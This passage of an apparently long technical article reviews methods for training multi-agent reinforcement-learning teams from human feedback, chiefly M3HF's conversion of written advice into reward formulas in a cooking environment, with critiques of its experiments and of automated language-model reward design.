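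The experiments did not test this danger. Simple rules acted as the teachers, and the rule for the first stage already penalised overflow at assembly and rewarded finished phones. Assembly's rule also penalised overflow at testing. When Mu and colleagues removed the safeguard in a particle task, performance stayed about the same apart from slight instability late in training. They attribute the similar performance to rules that already took the team's goal into account.

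The main baseline was QMIX trained on the true task reward. MAGPIE performed about as well on the production line and on three particle tasks, although in Spread it learned slightly more slowly and finished marginally lower. Results remained comparable when Mu and colleagues increased Spread from three agents to six. These are good results for a method that never uses the task reward, but someone had to write a scoring rule for every agent in its place.

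In a smaller test, MAGPIE outperformed two methods that learn from team-level comparisons, including the multi-agent preference transformer. The comparison was hardly fair, because Mu and colleagues imitated an overloaded human judge by giving the team-level methods a random label whenever the individual teachers disagreed. Three teachers with unrelated answers would disagree 75% of the time, and six would disagree 97% of the time. The rules that served as teachers probably agreed more often than that, but the test depends heavily on how often people would really answer at random.

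### Judging an agent together with its neighbours

An evaluator could also watch an agent and the teammates it interacts with most. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in a communication network. In a chain of four agents with a neighbourhood of one link, the evaluators for agent 2 see agents 1, 2 and 3. They could judge both sides of a handover without watching the whole team.

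The method updates each agent's policy directly from human comparisons, without training a reward model. Each agent makes a small random change to its policy, and evaluators compare clips from before and after the change. If 60% prefer the new clip, the agent moves its policy in the direction of the change, by an amount proportional to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 40% prefer it, the agent moves its policy equally far in the opposite direction. Judging agents individually makes credit assignment easier than judging the whole team, but an agent may still get credit for an improvement that its neighbour caused, because all the agents make their changes at the same time.

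Ignoring distant agents introduces an error, but Dai and colleagues prove that it shrinks as the neighbourhood grows. An agent's influence takes at least one time step to pass along each link, and later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, widening the neighbourhood from one link to five reduces this part of their error bound by about a third.

In a small grid world, four agents trained this way came close to the best possible result. They did better than agents trained with a centralised preference method or on the actual rewards. In a larger test, where 20 agents hunted 10 prey, wider neighbourhoods improved the results.

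The main grid-world experiment used 500 pairs of clips per agent for each update, with 1,000 simulated evaluators judging every pair. With four agents, each update needs two million judgments, which would be impractical to collect directly from people. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model trained on human preferences could supply them instead.

### Guiding one chosen agent

Guiding one agent and letting the others adapt may be enough. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a single agent a goal in addition to the team's task.

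The two cooks at the wall show why this can work. Suppose both are working alone, for a shared reward of 2, and the left cook gets an extra reward of 3 for passing. It now earns 3 by passing and 2 by working alone, so it starts to pass. The right cook then earns 10 by waiting and 0 by working alone, so it starts to wait, which brings both cooks to the better equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues' theory covers a narrower case, in which several equilibria are equally good for the task and people prefer one of them. For example, the score may be the same whether red or green delivers the salad, but a person may want red to do it. The extra goal must not conflict with the task.

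Liu and colleagues tested their method in a particle world and in *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In *Hanabi*, the extra reward measured how well the agents followed a convention that human players use. The method also gives the chosen agent a small additional network that takes in the agent's observations and a measure of the extra goal. Agents given the extra reward but not this network still achieved the extra goal but did worse at the main task.

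Guiding one agent worked about as well for the main task as guiding all of them, and it was more reliable at achieving the extra goal. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is hard to learn helpful, non-conflicting goals for several agents. However, they chose the agent in advance and leave how to choose it for future research. The designer also has to know how the agents influence one another and write a formula for the extra goal, whereas someone comparing clips only has to recognise good behaviour.

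### What individual judgements can miss

Suppose red chops the vegetables, green passes them across the counter and blue arranges them on a plate, but nobody has the job of carrying the plate to the delivery square, so it stays where it is. Three evaluators who each check one cook's job may all be satisfied. Someone watching the whole team would notice that the finished salad was still on the counter.

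Even accurate judgements of individual agents can keep a team from reaching a better joint strategy. If both cooks at the wall are working alone, each cook's teacher would be right to reject a change that only that cook makes. The idealised version of MAGPIE would therefore stop there. A person comparing clips of the pair would prefer the one in which they pass and wait, if such a clip existed.

One solution is to ask both kinds of question. DPM does this, and so do Kou and colleagues, who train their preference predictor on

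$$L = L_{\text{team}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{agent}}$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the individual judgements. Written advice can also combine the two, since one sentence can name a cook and describe what the team needs. For evaluators who compare clips, the additional cost is small: with three cooks, including the team question raises the number of answers per pair of clips from three to four.

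## Turning written advice into rewards during training

Someone watching the kitchen can write "I think the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion" in a few seconds. M3HF, the method Wang and colleagues tested in the kitchen, uses a language model to turn such sentences into reward formulas. The idea comes from earlier work on single robots.

### Earlier methods for one robot

An early method called L2R used two language models. The first filled in a template describing how a robot should move. The second turned this description into calls to reward formulas that engineers had written beforehand, such as one for the distance between two objects.

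*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 to write the whole reward as a Python program. An expert first describes the environment in code, including the properties of the robot and the objects. A user then states the goal in a sentence, GPT-4 writes the program, and the robot trains on it. Afterwards the user watches a video of the robot and writes a comment, GPT-4 revises the program, and a new policy trains on it.

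In one example, a user told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down but didn't specify which way up. After the user commented on the position of its torso, the robot was retrained and lay down as the user wanted. In a harder task, a robot arm had to stack one cube on another. Two rounds of comments raised its success rate from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 was also given an expert's reward program for a similar task. The increase was smaller without that program. Xie and colleagues intend the method for people who can't program, but they wrote the comments themselves.

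*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) normally runs without people. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, and the software trains a policy on each and reports how training went. The paper also tests a version in which GPT-4 writes one program per round and a person's comments replace the automatic report. This version taught a simulated humanoid to run, and 20 students compared the result with the best automatic version. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran a little slower but more steadily. The students only judged the videos, so the experiment does not show whether they could have written useful comments.

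### What happens at each pause

M3HF has to decide which agent a comment is about as well as what it means. Once a person has watched the rollouts and written advice, three steps follow:

1. A language model splits the advice into parts for particular cooks and a part for all of them.
2. For each part, the language model chooses a reward template and fills in the blanks.
3. The new reward joins the cook's pool of rewards, the software recalculates the weights, and training resumes.

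Wang and colleagues call each block of 5,000 episodes between pauses a generation, and they allow at most five rounds of advice.

Their mathematical model adds a set of possible messages to a Markov game, along with a policy $\pi^h$ for how the person would do the task. Advice reflects the difference between this policy and the agents' policies. The person doesn't have to be an expert, but the model assumes that the person starts out better than the agents, which is plausible when the agents are untrained cooks and the person knows how to make a salad.

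Advice also depends on which recordings the person sees. In the football experiment, Wang and colleagues typically showed the first 60 seconds of a four-and-a-half-minute match. A viewer could comment on the opening attack but not on how the team defended near the end.

M3HF returns to templates partly to save computation. Wang and colleagues argue that extending Eureka to teams by running separate trials for each agent's reward would require too much of it. If each of three cooks had 16 candidate rewards, testing every combination would take 4,096 training runs. This objection is weaker for the version of Eureka with human comments, which tests only one reward program per round.

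### From a sentence to a formula

The three main templates are:

| Template | Reward at each time step | Advice it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $-\lVert p(e_1) - p(e_2) \rVert$ | "Red should get the onion" |
| Action | 1 if the agent takes the desired action, otherwise 0 | "Green should do more chopping" |
| Status | 1 if an item has the desired status, otherwise 0 | "Get the lettuce chopped" |

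Here $p(e)$ is the position of an agent or item *e*. Other templates reward an agent for being within a set distance of something or for reaching a goal, penalise it for using time or energy, or add several rewards together.

The language model receives a list of the 32 numbers in an agent's observation. Counting from zero, numbers 6 and 7 are the onion's coordinates, and 19 and 20 are those of agent 1, which Wang and colleagues treat as the red chef in their example. The sentence about the onion then becomes

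$$R = -\sqrt{(o_{19} - o_6)^2 + (o_{20} - o_7)^2}$$

where $o_n$ is number *n* in the list. If red is three squares to the left of the onion and four squares above it, the reward is −5. If red stands next to the onion, the reward is −1.

Templates limit what a reward can express. When Xie and colleagues adapted L2R to their robot tasks, it did poorly with objects such as chairs because its formulas treat an object as a single point. This weakness matters less in the kitchen, where every item fits into one square. Ma and colleagues found that L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on complicated ones, such as those involving robot hands.

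*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, requires reward code to compile, run and match what the person meant. Simple templates make the first two requirements easier to meet, but a formula can run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour.

### How the weights change

Each cook has its own pool, which at first contains only the task reward. During training, the cook receives a weighted sum of all the rewards in its pool:

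$$\hat R^i(s,a) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{i,m}\, R^i_m(s,a)$$

where *M* is the number of rewards in cook *i*'s pool and $w_{i,m}$ is the weight of reward *m*. The weights follow four rules:

1. **Initial weight.** A new reward starts with a weight of 1/*M*, where *M* includes the new reward.
2. **Decay.** The software multiplies each older weight by $\alpha^{M-m}$, where α is between 0 and 1, so older rewards shrink more.
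3. **Normalisation.** The software divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. **Adjustment.** If the agents' score on the task reward rises after they train with the new reward, that reward's weight goes up by a small amount β. Otherwise it goes down by β, but not below zero.

The first rule follows the published algorithm, but the paper's main text gives 1/(*M* + 1). The algorithm also places the adjustment before training resumes, although the adjustment depends on a score that is only available after the next generation. The example below therefore makes the adjustment at the following pause.

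### The onion sentence over two generations

The paper gives no values for the weights α and β, so this example uses made-up values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.1.

At the first pause, the person writes the sentence about the onion, which adds the distance reward to red's pool. Green and blue get no advice, so they keep only the task reward. The team's score rises during generation 1. At the second pause, the person writes "Red should make sure the onion gets chopped", and the language model chooses the status template.

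| Stage | Task reward | Distance to onion | Onion chopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 1 | – | – |
| First pause, after adding and decay | 0.900 | 0.500 | – |
| **Weights in generation 1** | **0.643** | **0.357** | – |
| Score rises, so the newest weight gains 0.1 | 0.643 | 0.457 | – |
| Second pause, after adding and decay | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.333 |
| **Weights in generation 2** | **0.411** | **0.325** | **0.263** |

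In generation 1, red's reward at an ordinary time step is 0.643 × (−0.1) + 0.357 × (−3) = −1.14 when red is three squares from the onion, and −0.42 when it is one square away. Moving toward the onion therefore raises red's reward long before the team first delivers a salad.

If the score had fallen in generation 1, the distance reward's weight would have dropped to 0.257 at the second pause. In generation 2, it would have been 0.213 and the task reward's weight would have been 0.480, so the old advice would still have influenced red, but less.

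The task reward decays along with the advice. A delivered salad is worth 200 to red before any advice, 129 in generation 1 and 82 in generation 2, while green and blue still receive the full 200. If red got new advice at four pauses and the software made no adjustments, a delivery would earn red 42. An earlier equation in the paper adds the advice to the task reward at full strength, but the algorithm treats the task reward like any other reward in the pool.

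The adjustment rule is also crude. It changes the weight by the same amount whether the score rises by 1 point or by 150. All the cooks share the task reward, so if red gets good advice and green gets bad advice at the same pause, the weights of both pieces of advice rise or fall together. The score may rise just because the cooks had another 5,000 episodes of practice. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that decay and adjustment limit the harm from poor advice.

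The rule can also penalise advice that people like. The official measure of success for Eureka's humanoid was forward speed, so M3HF's rule would have reduced the weight given to comments that made the humanoid steadier but slower.

### Standing beside the onion

The distance reward is highest when red and the onion are in the same place, so red can maximize it by picking up the onion and never letting go. Putting the onion on a cutting board leaves red one square away, which lowers the reward by 0.357 per time step in generation 1.

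Red would still get more reward by helping to deliver the salad, which is worth 129 to it. But cooks that have never delivered anything have never received that reward, and holding on to an onion is much easier to learn than making a salad.

The person would probably notice the problem at the next pause and write "Red should put the onion on the board". The language model might then add a reward for being near the board, but the original reward would stay in the pool. Red would have an incentive to put the onion down and a conflicting incentive to keep holding it, until the older reward decayed enough to be unimportant.

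A potential-based reward would avoid most of this because it depends on changes in distance, so waiting beside the onion would earn almost nothing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) takes a similar approach for simulated robots, with a prompt that emphasises bonuses for progress towards a target. Like the simulated cyclist's reward, these bonuses need a penalty for moving away.

Straight-line distance causes a different problem in layout B. If the onion is on the far side of the dividing wall, the distance reward draws red to the part of the wall nearest the onion, but *ToMacVF* points out that a routine such as "get the onion" ends immediately. Red can do nothing at the wall until another cook passes the onion across, so the useful advice would have been for that cook.

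### Small rewards against one delivery

Normalising the weights so that they add up to 1 doesn't put the rewards on the same scale. Suppose red averages three squares from the onion over a 200-step episode. With the weights from generation 1, the distance reward subtracts 0.357 × 3 × 200 = 214 from red's total reward, which is more than the 129 it would receive for delivering the salad.

If the language model had chosen the action template instead, going to get the onion once might have earned red 0.357 in total. So the same sentence can lead to a reward that dominates the task or one that hardly matters, depending on the template.

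A common scale would help. *CRAFT* (2025), a method in which language models coach teams of robots, prompts the model to keep the total reward between 0 and 1. In the kitchen, dividing each distance by 8.5, roughly the length of the grid's diagonal, would reduce the penalty of 214 to about 25.

Even small rewards can outweigh a delivery if they continue long enough. Suppose the person tells all the cooks at the first pause to get the tomato chopped, at the second the lettuce, and at the third the onion, and the language model uses the status template each time. With α = 0.9 and no adjustments, the task reward has a weight of 0.308, and the three status rewards have a combined weight of 0.692.

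Once all three vegetables are ready, each cook receives 0.692 per time step, less 0.031 for the time penalty, until the episode ends. Delivering the salad earns 0.308 × 200 = 61.5 but stops these rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying delivery by one step reduces its value by about 0.62 and earns the cook 0.66. The cooks therefore earn slightly more by delaying delivery, although each piece of advice was sensible. Giving each status reward only once would prevent this, but that requires knowing whether the onion has just been chopped or was chopped long ago, and the formula uses only the current time step.

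### Advice that no template fits

The prompt asks the language model for a Python function of the agent's observation and its current action. Some advice requires information that neither contains:

| Advice | What the formula would need | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Take turns fetching the plates" | Who fetched the last plate | Any record of earlier time steps |
| "Hurry up in the second half" | The current time step | A clock |
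| "Don't pick up a plate until something is chopped" | Whether a cook is holding a plate | An entry for what each cook is holding |
| "Work together more smoothly" | A measure of smooth teamwork | A definition |

The third piece of advice might still work if the formula counted a cook as holding a plate whenever the cook and the plate have the same coordinates. But the prompt lists "holding an item" as an example of a state that a formula can reward and doesn't explain how to detect it. It also lists a penalty for time taken, although the observation doesn't include the time.

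The prompt also has no option for reporting that no formula fits the advice. The language model may then return the closest one, and the person, who sees only the next rollouts, may not realise that the software misinterpreted the advice. The *CRAFT* prompt at least includes a warning that advice may not account for what information the reward function can use.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper, argues that a written instruction for robots to work together efficiently without collisions is more expressive than any numerical reward. The agents still have to train on a number, though, so the language model's reward formula has to specify any trade-off that the instruction leaves open.

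### Advice about timing

Suppose the person writes "Blue should bring the plate just as red finishes chopping the onion". The language model could combine two templates, one that pays 1 when the plate is near the board and one that pays 1 when the onion is chopped. M3HF's combined template adds them up:

| | Onion not chopped | Onion chopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Plate elsewhere** | 0 | 1 |
| **Plate near the board** | 1 | 2 |

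Bringing the plate earns blue an extra 1 per time step whether or not the onion is ready. Blue's best response is to bring it at the start and leave it there, where it may get in red's way.

Multiplying the two rewards would give 1 only when the plate is near the board and the onion is chopped. Blue would then be neither rewarded nor penalised for arriving early. To discourage early arrival, the formula would also have to penalise having the plate near the board before the onion is chopped. The language model could write this in Python, but it would have to go beyond the template's sum and work out details that the person never mentioned.

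Blue also has to learn when to leave. Chopping takes three time steps, so if the plate is six steps from the board, blue must leave before red starts chopping. The reward doesn't need to specify this, because blue can learn to anticipate red through trial and error. But if red is too far for blue to see, blue may have no way of knowing when to leave, however good the reward formula is.

### What experts still have to supply

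The person watching the kitchen needs no programming skills, but M3HF relies on technical work done beforehand. Someone has to write the task reward and the templates, choose α and β, and decide when to pause training and which recordings to show. Someone also has to label the observation to give the language model the meaning of each number.

Much of this work has to be redone for a new environment. In football, for example, one piece of advice was that "agents should run into space". The kitchen templates have no entity called "space", so an expert would have to define it, for instance as the distance to the nearest opponent.

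The single-robot methods have similar requirements. Text2Reward needs an expert's description of the environment in code. Eureka extracts the relevant parts of the environment's source code automatically, but the code still has to be understandable. In one test with a simulated humanoid, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code comments that explain the 376 numbers in the humanoid's observation.

Agent labels are easy to get wrong. In M3HF's main example, agent 1 is the red chef, but the prompt that splits up advice describes agent 1 as green, agent 2 as rose and agent 3 as blue. The prompt's sample answer also starts counting from agent 0. If the language model sent advice for "red" to agent 1 under that prompt, the green chef would start going for the onion. The person giving advice would see the wrong chef doing this at the next pause, but finding out why would take someone who can read the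 code.

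## How human feedback compared with standard multi-agent methods

In the kitchen environment, M3HF scored higher than every method Wang and colleagues compared it with. However, the main comparison methods received no human advice, and the paper does not describe the people who gave the advice. The results are therefore stronger evidence that advice can help a team learn than that M3HF is a particularly good way to collect and use advice.

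### The kitchen experiments

The experiments covered three kitchen layouts and two recipes, a lettuce and tomato salad and a harder version that adds onion. Every method trained for 1,000 iterations, or about 25,000 episodes, on each of the six combinations. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the networks' starting values.

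M3HF trained its cooks with IPPO and up to five rounds of advice. There were three baselines:

- **IPPO** with only the task reward.
- **MAPPO** with only the task reward.
- **A macro-action baseline**, which is the average of two methods from Xiao and colleagues. Mac-IAICC gives each cook its own policy and its own critic, and the critics use information from all the cooks. Mac-CAC controls all the cooks with a single policy.

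Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings for IPPO and MAPPO and kept the best ones. M3HF and plain IPPO used the same settings, so better tuning is unlikely to explain the gap between them. This makes IPPO the most informative of the three baselines.

M3HF learned faster than all three and finished with better performance in every combination. With the two-vegetable salad, it reached what Wang and colleagues regard as optimal performance in fewer than five rounds of advice. They show these results as learning curves and give exact scores only for further tests on the three-vegetable salad in layout B.

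### What parsing, weighting and repetition added

In two of those further tests, Wang and colleagues removed parts of M3HF to see how much each part mattered. The table shows the average task reward and its standard deviation over three seeds. The last column is a rough estimate of how often the cooks delivered the right salad.

| Version | Score | Estimated deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Advice turned directly into rewards, with minimal structure | 45.3 ± 5.2 | 17–27% |
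| Advice parsed by a language model, without weight adjustment | 68.7 ± 4.1 | 28–37% |
| One round of advice at the start | 43.1 ± 10.3 | 16–26% |
| Full M3HF | 102.7 ± 10.8 | 44–51% |

The estimates assume that a successful episode lasts 80 time steps and scores 222, that an unsuccessful one scores between −20 and 10, and that nobody delivers a wrong dish. On these assumptions, even the full method delivered the salad in only about half of episodes.

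Parsing the advice raised the score by 23 points, and adjusting the weights added another 34. Both effects are large compared with the variation between seeds, but their size is uncertain because each version was run only three times. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of weight adjustment extends from about 10 points to almost 60. Repeating a run with new seeds also can't show how much the result depends on the adviser, which would require comparing advice from different people.

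The test with one round of advice doesn't separate two possible benefits of repetition. A person who advises the cooks five times gives more advice and can also respond to new mistakes. Giving another team five pieces of advice at the start would separate these benefits. If that team also scored about 43, the benefit would have to come from watching the cooks and responding to what they do.

### Against handwritten individual rewards

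Wang and colleagues also compared M3HF with IRAT, which trains each agent on both an individual reward and the team reward. They wrote the individual rewards themselves and reported three scores for IRAT.

| Method | Training iterations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 1,000 | 27.4 |
| IRAT, lowest score | 1,000 | 33.8 |
| IRAT, middle score | 1,000 | 34.5 |
| IRAT, highest score | 1,000 | 94.9 |
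| M3HF | 400 | 164.8 |

The comparison with IRAT is more demanding than the one with IPPO because IRAT also benefits from human knowledge. With 60% less training, M3HF scored 74% higher than the best IRAT result.

IRAT's best score was almost three times its other two scores, so its performance depended heavily on how it was set up. A different designer might have written better or worse rewards. Wang and colleagues had little reason to spend as much effort on IRAT's rewards as on their own method.

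IRAT's individual rewards also stay fixed during training, while M3HF's adviser can watch the cooks and respond. An engineer who watched the same rollouts could rewrite a handwritten reward that was failing. Without a comparison to rewards revised this way, it is unclear whether M3HF did better because people gave advice in ordinary language or because they had several chances to correct the reward.

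### Scores and penalties that do not match

On the three-vegetable salad in layout B, M3HF scores 164.8 in the comparison with IRAT but 102.7 in the tests of its components. Its lead over the best IRAT result is 70 points with the higher score but only 8 with the lower one, which is less than the standard deviation of M3HF's own score.

The paper's June 2025 version, which has an ICML footer, doesn't explain the difference. The 102.7 may be an average over the whole of training, and the 164.8 a score at a single point. For example, a team that scored 10 for the first 400 iterations and 164.8 for the remaining 600 would average 102.9. The two figures would then be compatible, but comparing 102.7 with IRAT's scores at the end of training would be wrong.

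The scores are also hard to reconcile with the timing of the advice. Five equal generations in 1,000 iterations would put a pause after every 200. By iteration 400, the cooks would have trained on only one round of advice, yet they scored 164.8, compared with 43.1 after one round in the other test. The score of 43.1 may be lower partly because that advice came at the very start, before the adviser had seen trained cooks make mistakes. The cooks who scored 164.8 may also have received more than one round, because M3HF can pause early if the average score has stopped changing.

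The June 2025 version also gives two penalties for a wrong dish, 50 and 5, without explaining why. If the two tests used different penalties, an average of 1.4 wrong deliveries per episode would be enough to produce the 62-point gap between the scores.

The penalty also affects what the cooks learn. Suppose a cook is about to deliver a dish that has probability *p* of being right. Ignoring later rewards, delivery is worthwhile on average if

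$$200p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{200 + c}$$

where *c* is the penalty. With a penalty of 5, *p* has to be above 2.4%. With a penalty of 50, it has to be above 20%. Cooks that don't know the recipe will get most of their early deliveries wrong, so the larger penalty could teach them to avoid the delivery square altogether. That would hurt IPPO and MAPPO more than M3HF, whose adviser can tell the cooks what to deliver.

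The layouts' labels are also inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues put the dividing wall in layout B. The appendix by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this, since it gives the routine for using the central counter only to cooks in B, but one of their figure captions describes C as the divided kitchen. These discrepancies don't show that M3HF's advantage is false, but they make its size hard to determine.

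### Five-a-side football

Wang and colleagues also tested M3HF in Google Research Football, where five trained players faced five players controlled by the game's built-in AI at its hard setting. The baselines were again IPPO, MAPPO and a macro-action method. The paper presents the results as a chart with five measures:

- the share of matches won
- the goal difference
- the number of good shots
- the number of interceptions
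- the total distance that the players moved

M3HF beat all the baselines on most of these measures, including the share of matches won. The football result is valuable because the game is very different from the kitchen task, with continuous movement, an opposing team and matches 15 times as long as a kitchen episode.

Wang and colleagues treat total movement as a sign of coordination, but part of the advice was to run into space, so more running may only show that the players followed it. Five players who all chased the ball would also cover a lot of ground. Wins and goal difference are better measures because they don't depend on what the adviser asked for.

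The football experiment has the same main weakness as the kitchen experiments, since only M3HF received human advice. It also does not test M3HF's parts separately, so it can't show whether parsing and weight adjustment matter as much in football as in the kitchen.

### What the baselines did not know

The cooks start without knowing the recipe, and Xiao and colleagues describe this as the task's main challenge. The person giving advice knows the recipe and can pass it on. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the cooks had served the wrong kind of salad, and the person pointed this out and told them to cut and mix the ingredients before serving. Cooks trained with IPPO or MAPPO had to learn the same facts by trial and error.

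Part of M3HF's lead over IPPO therefore comes from knowing the recipe. A simple way to measure how much would be to give IPPO a potential-based shaping reward that rises with each vegetable chopped and each chopped vegetable put on the plate. The task reward already gives 10 for chopping, so an engineer would mainly have to add a reward for plating. If this version of IPPO matched M3HF, the advantage of written advice in the kitchen would be that people without programming skills can give it.

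The macro-action baseline has a different weakness because it averages the scores of Mac-IAICC and Mac-CAC. Xiao and colleagues found that Mac-CAC was not competitive with Mac-IAICC in layout B, so the average there is lower than Mac-IAICC's own score. If Mac-IAICC scored 120 and Mac-CAC scored 40, for example, the baseline would be 80, and M3HF could beat it with 100 while losing to Mac-IAICC. Xiao and colleagues also ran 20 independent trials of each method, which gives a much better idea of typical performance than three.

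Better learning algorithms can also learn this kitchen task without human advice. *Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced MVD, a method for teams whose members start and finish their routines at different times. Suppose the red cook is still chopping when the blue cook decides whether to get a plate. Many methods ignore the unfinished chopping or treat red as doing nothing at that moment. MVD treats red as choosing to chop again, and it learns how the value of blue's decision depends on that choice.

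In layout B, IPPO, Mac-IAICC and several other methods struggled, while MVD learned the task. The experiment used five seeds and about 5.05 million time steps, very close to the 5.12 million that 1,000 iterations of M3HF's training would take. MVD's scores can't be compared directly with M3HF's because of the uncertainty about penalties and layouts. Still, agents can learn the kitchen task without human advice, and a fair test should include a method like MVD. The two could also be combined, since MVD improves how agents learn from a reward and M3HF changes the reward itself.

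### Who gave the advice

Wang and colleagues write in the abstract that M3HF involves people with diverse levels of expertise. But they don't report how many people took part, how much they knew about reinforcement learning or how long they spent giving advice. The test with poor advice doesn't provide this information either, because they simulated that advice.

The adviser's background could matter even though everyone writes in ordinary language. Someone who understands the kitchen and knows M3HF's templates would tend to write advice that fits one of them. A newcomer who also understands the kitchen might write "Stop getting in each other's way", which fits none of them well. The first person's advice would probably lead to a much more useful reward.

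Feedback also depends on how much of the team's play the adviser sees. Wang and colleagues prove that the average reward in a rollout approaches the policy's true average as the rollout gets longer, if the policy stays fixed and the environment meets certain conditions. But kitchen episodes last at most 200 time steps. If a team delivers the salad in half of its episodes, an adviser who watches one episode will see only a success or only a failure. An adviser who watches five has about a 94% chance of seeing at least one of each.

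In a lay summary for the ICML conference, Wang and colleagues say their method makes multi-agent learning faster, more reliable and easier to interpret. The learning curves support the claim about speed, at least compared with methods that receive no advice. The evidence on reliability is weaker, since each version has only three runs and the full method's scores varied more between seeds than those of the two versions without weight adjustment. A written sentence and a short formula are easier to read than a neural network, but the researchers did not test whether people could use them to predict or correct the agents' behaviour.

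### Equal time for each kind of feedback

A fairer test would give people equal time to help the agents in different ways. The table shows one possible design, in which each participant has an hour. Non-experts would be recruited from outside computer science and would have had no part in developing any of the methods.

| Participants | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Programmers | Write a reward in code, watch rollouts and revise it |
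| Non-experts with a form | Choose reward templates from a menu and fill in the blanks |
| Non-experts comparing clips | Judge pairs of clips, with questions about the team and each cook |
| Non-experts giving advice | Watch rollouts and write comments in five rounds of 12 minutes |

At the contractors' pace in 2017, participants could make 720 to 1,200 comparisons in an hour. Clips of three cooks would probably take longer to judge. At 15 seconds per comparison, participants could make 240 in an hour.

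The form would show how much the language model contributes. It would offer the same templates as M3HF, but people would choose the cook, the item and the type of reward themselves. If they did equally well with the form, M3HF's main advantage in this kitchen would be convenience. If they did much worse, the language model would be adding something valuable, such as working out which template suits a vague comment.

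All the groups should use the same learning algorithm, number of training steps and schedule of pauses. The test should also include MVD and IPPO without any help, to show how much people add. It should separately count the time experts spend preparing templates, labelling observations and describing the environment, because an hour of advice may also require several days of an engineer's work to make it usable. That preparation could still be worthwhile if it served many people or tasks.

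The number of participants matters more than the number of training runs per person. With 20 people in each group and three runs per person, researchers could distinguish differences between people from chance differences between runs. Sixty runs based on one person's advice would give a precise estimate of the quality of that person's advice, but not of anyone else's.

The tasks should be new to the people who wrote the templates, because templates designed for a known kitchen may happen to include the rewards it needs. Researchers should also measure more than the task reward. For example, other participants could watch the finished teams, without knowing how each was trained, and judge how well the agents worked together. Comparisons might do better on this measure than on the task reward, since people can recognise smooth teamwork without describing it.

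As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of M3HF or used it as a baseline in a later study. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), which studies similar kitchens, used a language model to develop one reward program for a family of related tasks. On two kitchen layouts that were unavailable during reward design, the program raised scores by 58.2% and 52.5% over the default rewards. An equal-time test should therefore also include agents whose rewards come from a language model without human feedback.

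## Rewards written by language models without people

M3HF requires a person to watch the cooks at each pause. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could do this instead, but its advice brought little benefit. They showed the recordings, at one frame per second, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret video. In the prompt, they named the dish and asked for specific suggestions. When the cooks served the wrong salad, Gemini missed the mistake and gave vague suggestions such as "improve coordination", which are hard to turn into a reward.

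Google has long since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, so this test shows little about what current models could do. The prompt may also have limited the model, because it listed the cooks' actions as moving and interacting and left out routines such as "get the tomato". In most newer studies, the model writes the whole reward program and software tests it.

### How automated reward design works

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, applied this approach to kitchens with two cooks. Their method follows much the same cycle as Eureka's automatic version:

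1. A language model reads the environment's code, or a description of the task and the data that the simulator records, and writes several reward programs.
2. Software checks that each program runs and keeps its rewards within set limits. If a program crashes, the model sees the error message and tries again.
3. A new team trains from scratch with each program.
4. Software scores each team on the task reward alone and summarises how the agents behaved.
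5. The model reads the results and writes better programs.

During training, each agent receives the task reward plus a weighted shaping reward from the program. The fourth step excludes the shaping reward, so the search can reject many bad programs. For example, it would drop a program with the onion bonus because that program would lead to a poor score on the task.

Urgun and Gungor ran two rounds of four programs in each kitchen. Each soup the cooks delivered earned 20 points. The table shows average task returns.

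| Kitchen | Task reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

In Forced Coordination, the cooks can make soup only by handing things to each other. A program that rewards just one of them gives the other little guidance, so the summary in step four includes a measure of imbalance. For two cooks with total shaping rewards $S_1$ and $S_2$, it is essentially

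$$\Delta = \frac{|S_1 - S_2|}{|S_1| + |S_2|}$$

If one cook collects 30 and the other 10, the imbalance is 0.5. The imbalance fell substantially between rounds in Forced Coordination. The summary also includes measures of how closely the cooks' shaping rewards rise and fall together and how strongly their actions depend on each other. Urgun and Gungor did not run the search without these measures, so it is unclear how much the measures helped.

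The baseline was also weak. It had no reward shaping, and even a simple handwritten bonus for filling the pot might have beaten it. The paper reports the variation between evaluation episodes but not between repeated training runs. One baseline score also looks wrong. In Coordination Ring, the cooks averaged 0.15 deliveries, which would be worth 3 points, but the paper reports 13.

### GARDEN: one reward for a family of tasks

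A reward written for one kitchen may fail in another, so GARDEN develops a single reward program for a family of scenarios. Urgun, who published the method in October 2026, tested it on two-cook kitchens and on SMAX, a fast remake of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. In each family, GARDEN developed the program on three scenarios, and new teams then trained with the finished program on two hidden ones.

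The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, can read the code of the environment and the learning algorithm, open recordings of the agents and write its own programs to analyse them. It develops six candidate rewards over three rounds and can request up to two trial training runs for each.

A program can give each agent a different reward and store limited information about the current episode, so it could handle advice such as "take turns fetching the plates", which M3HF's formulas cannot.

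A fixed rule, not the model, selects the final program. It calculates

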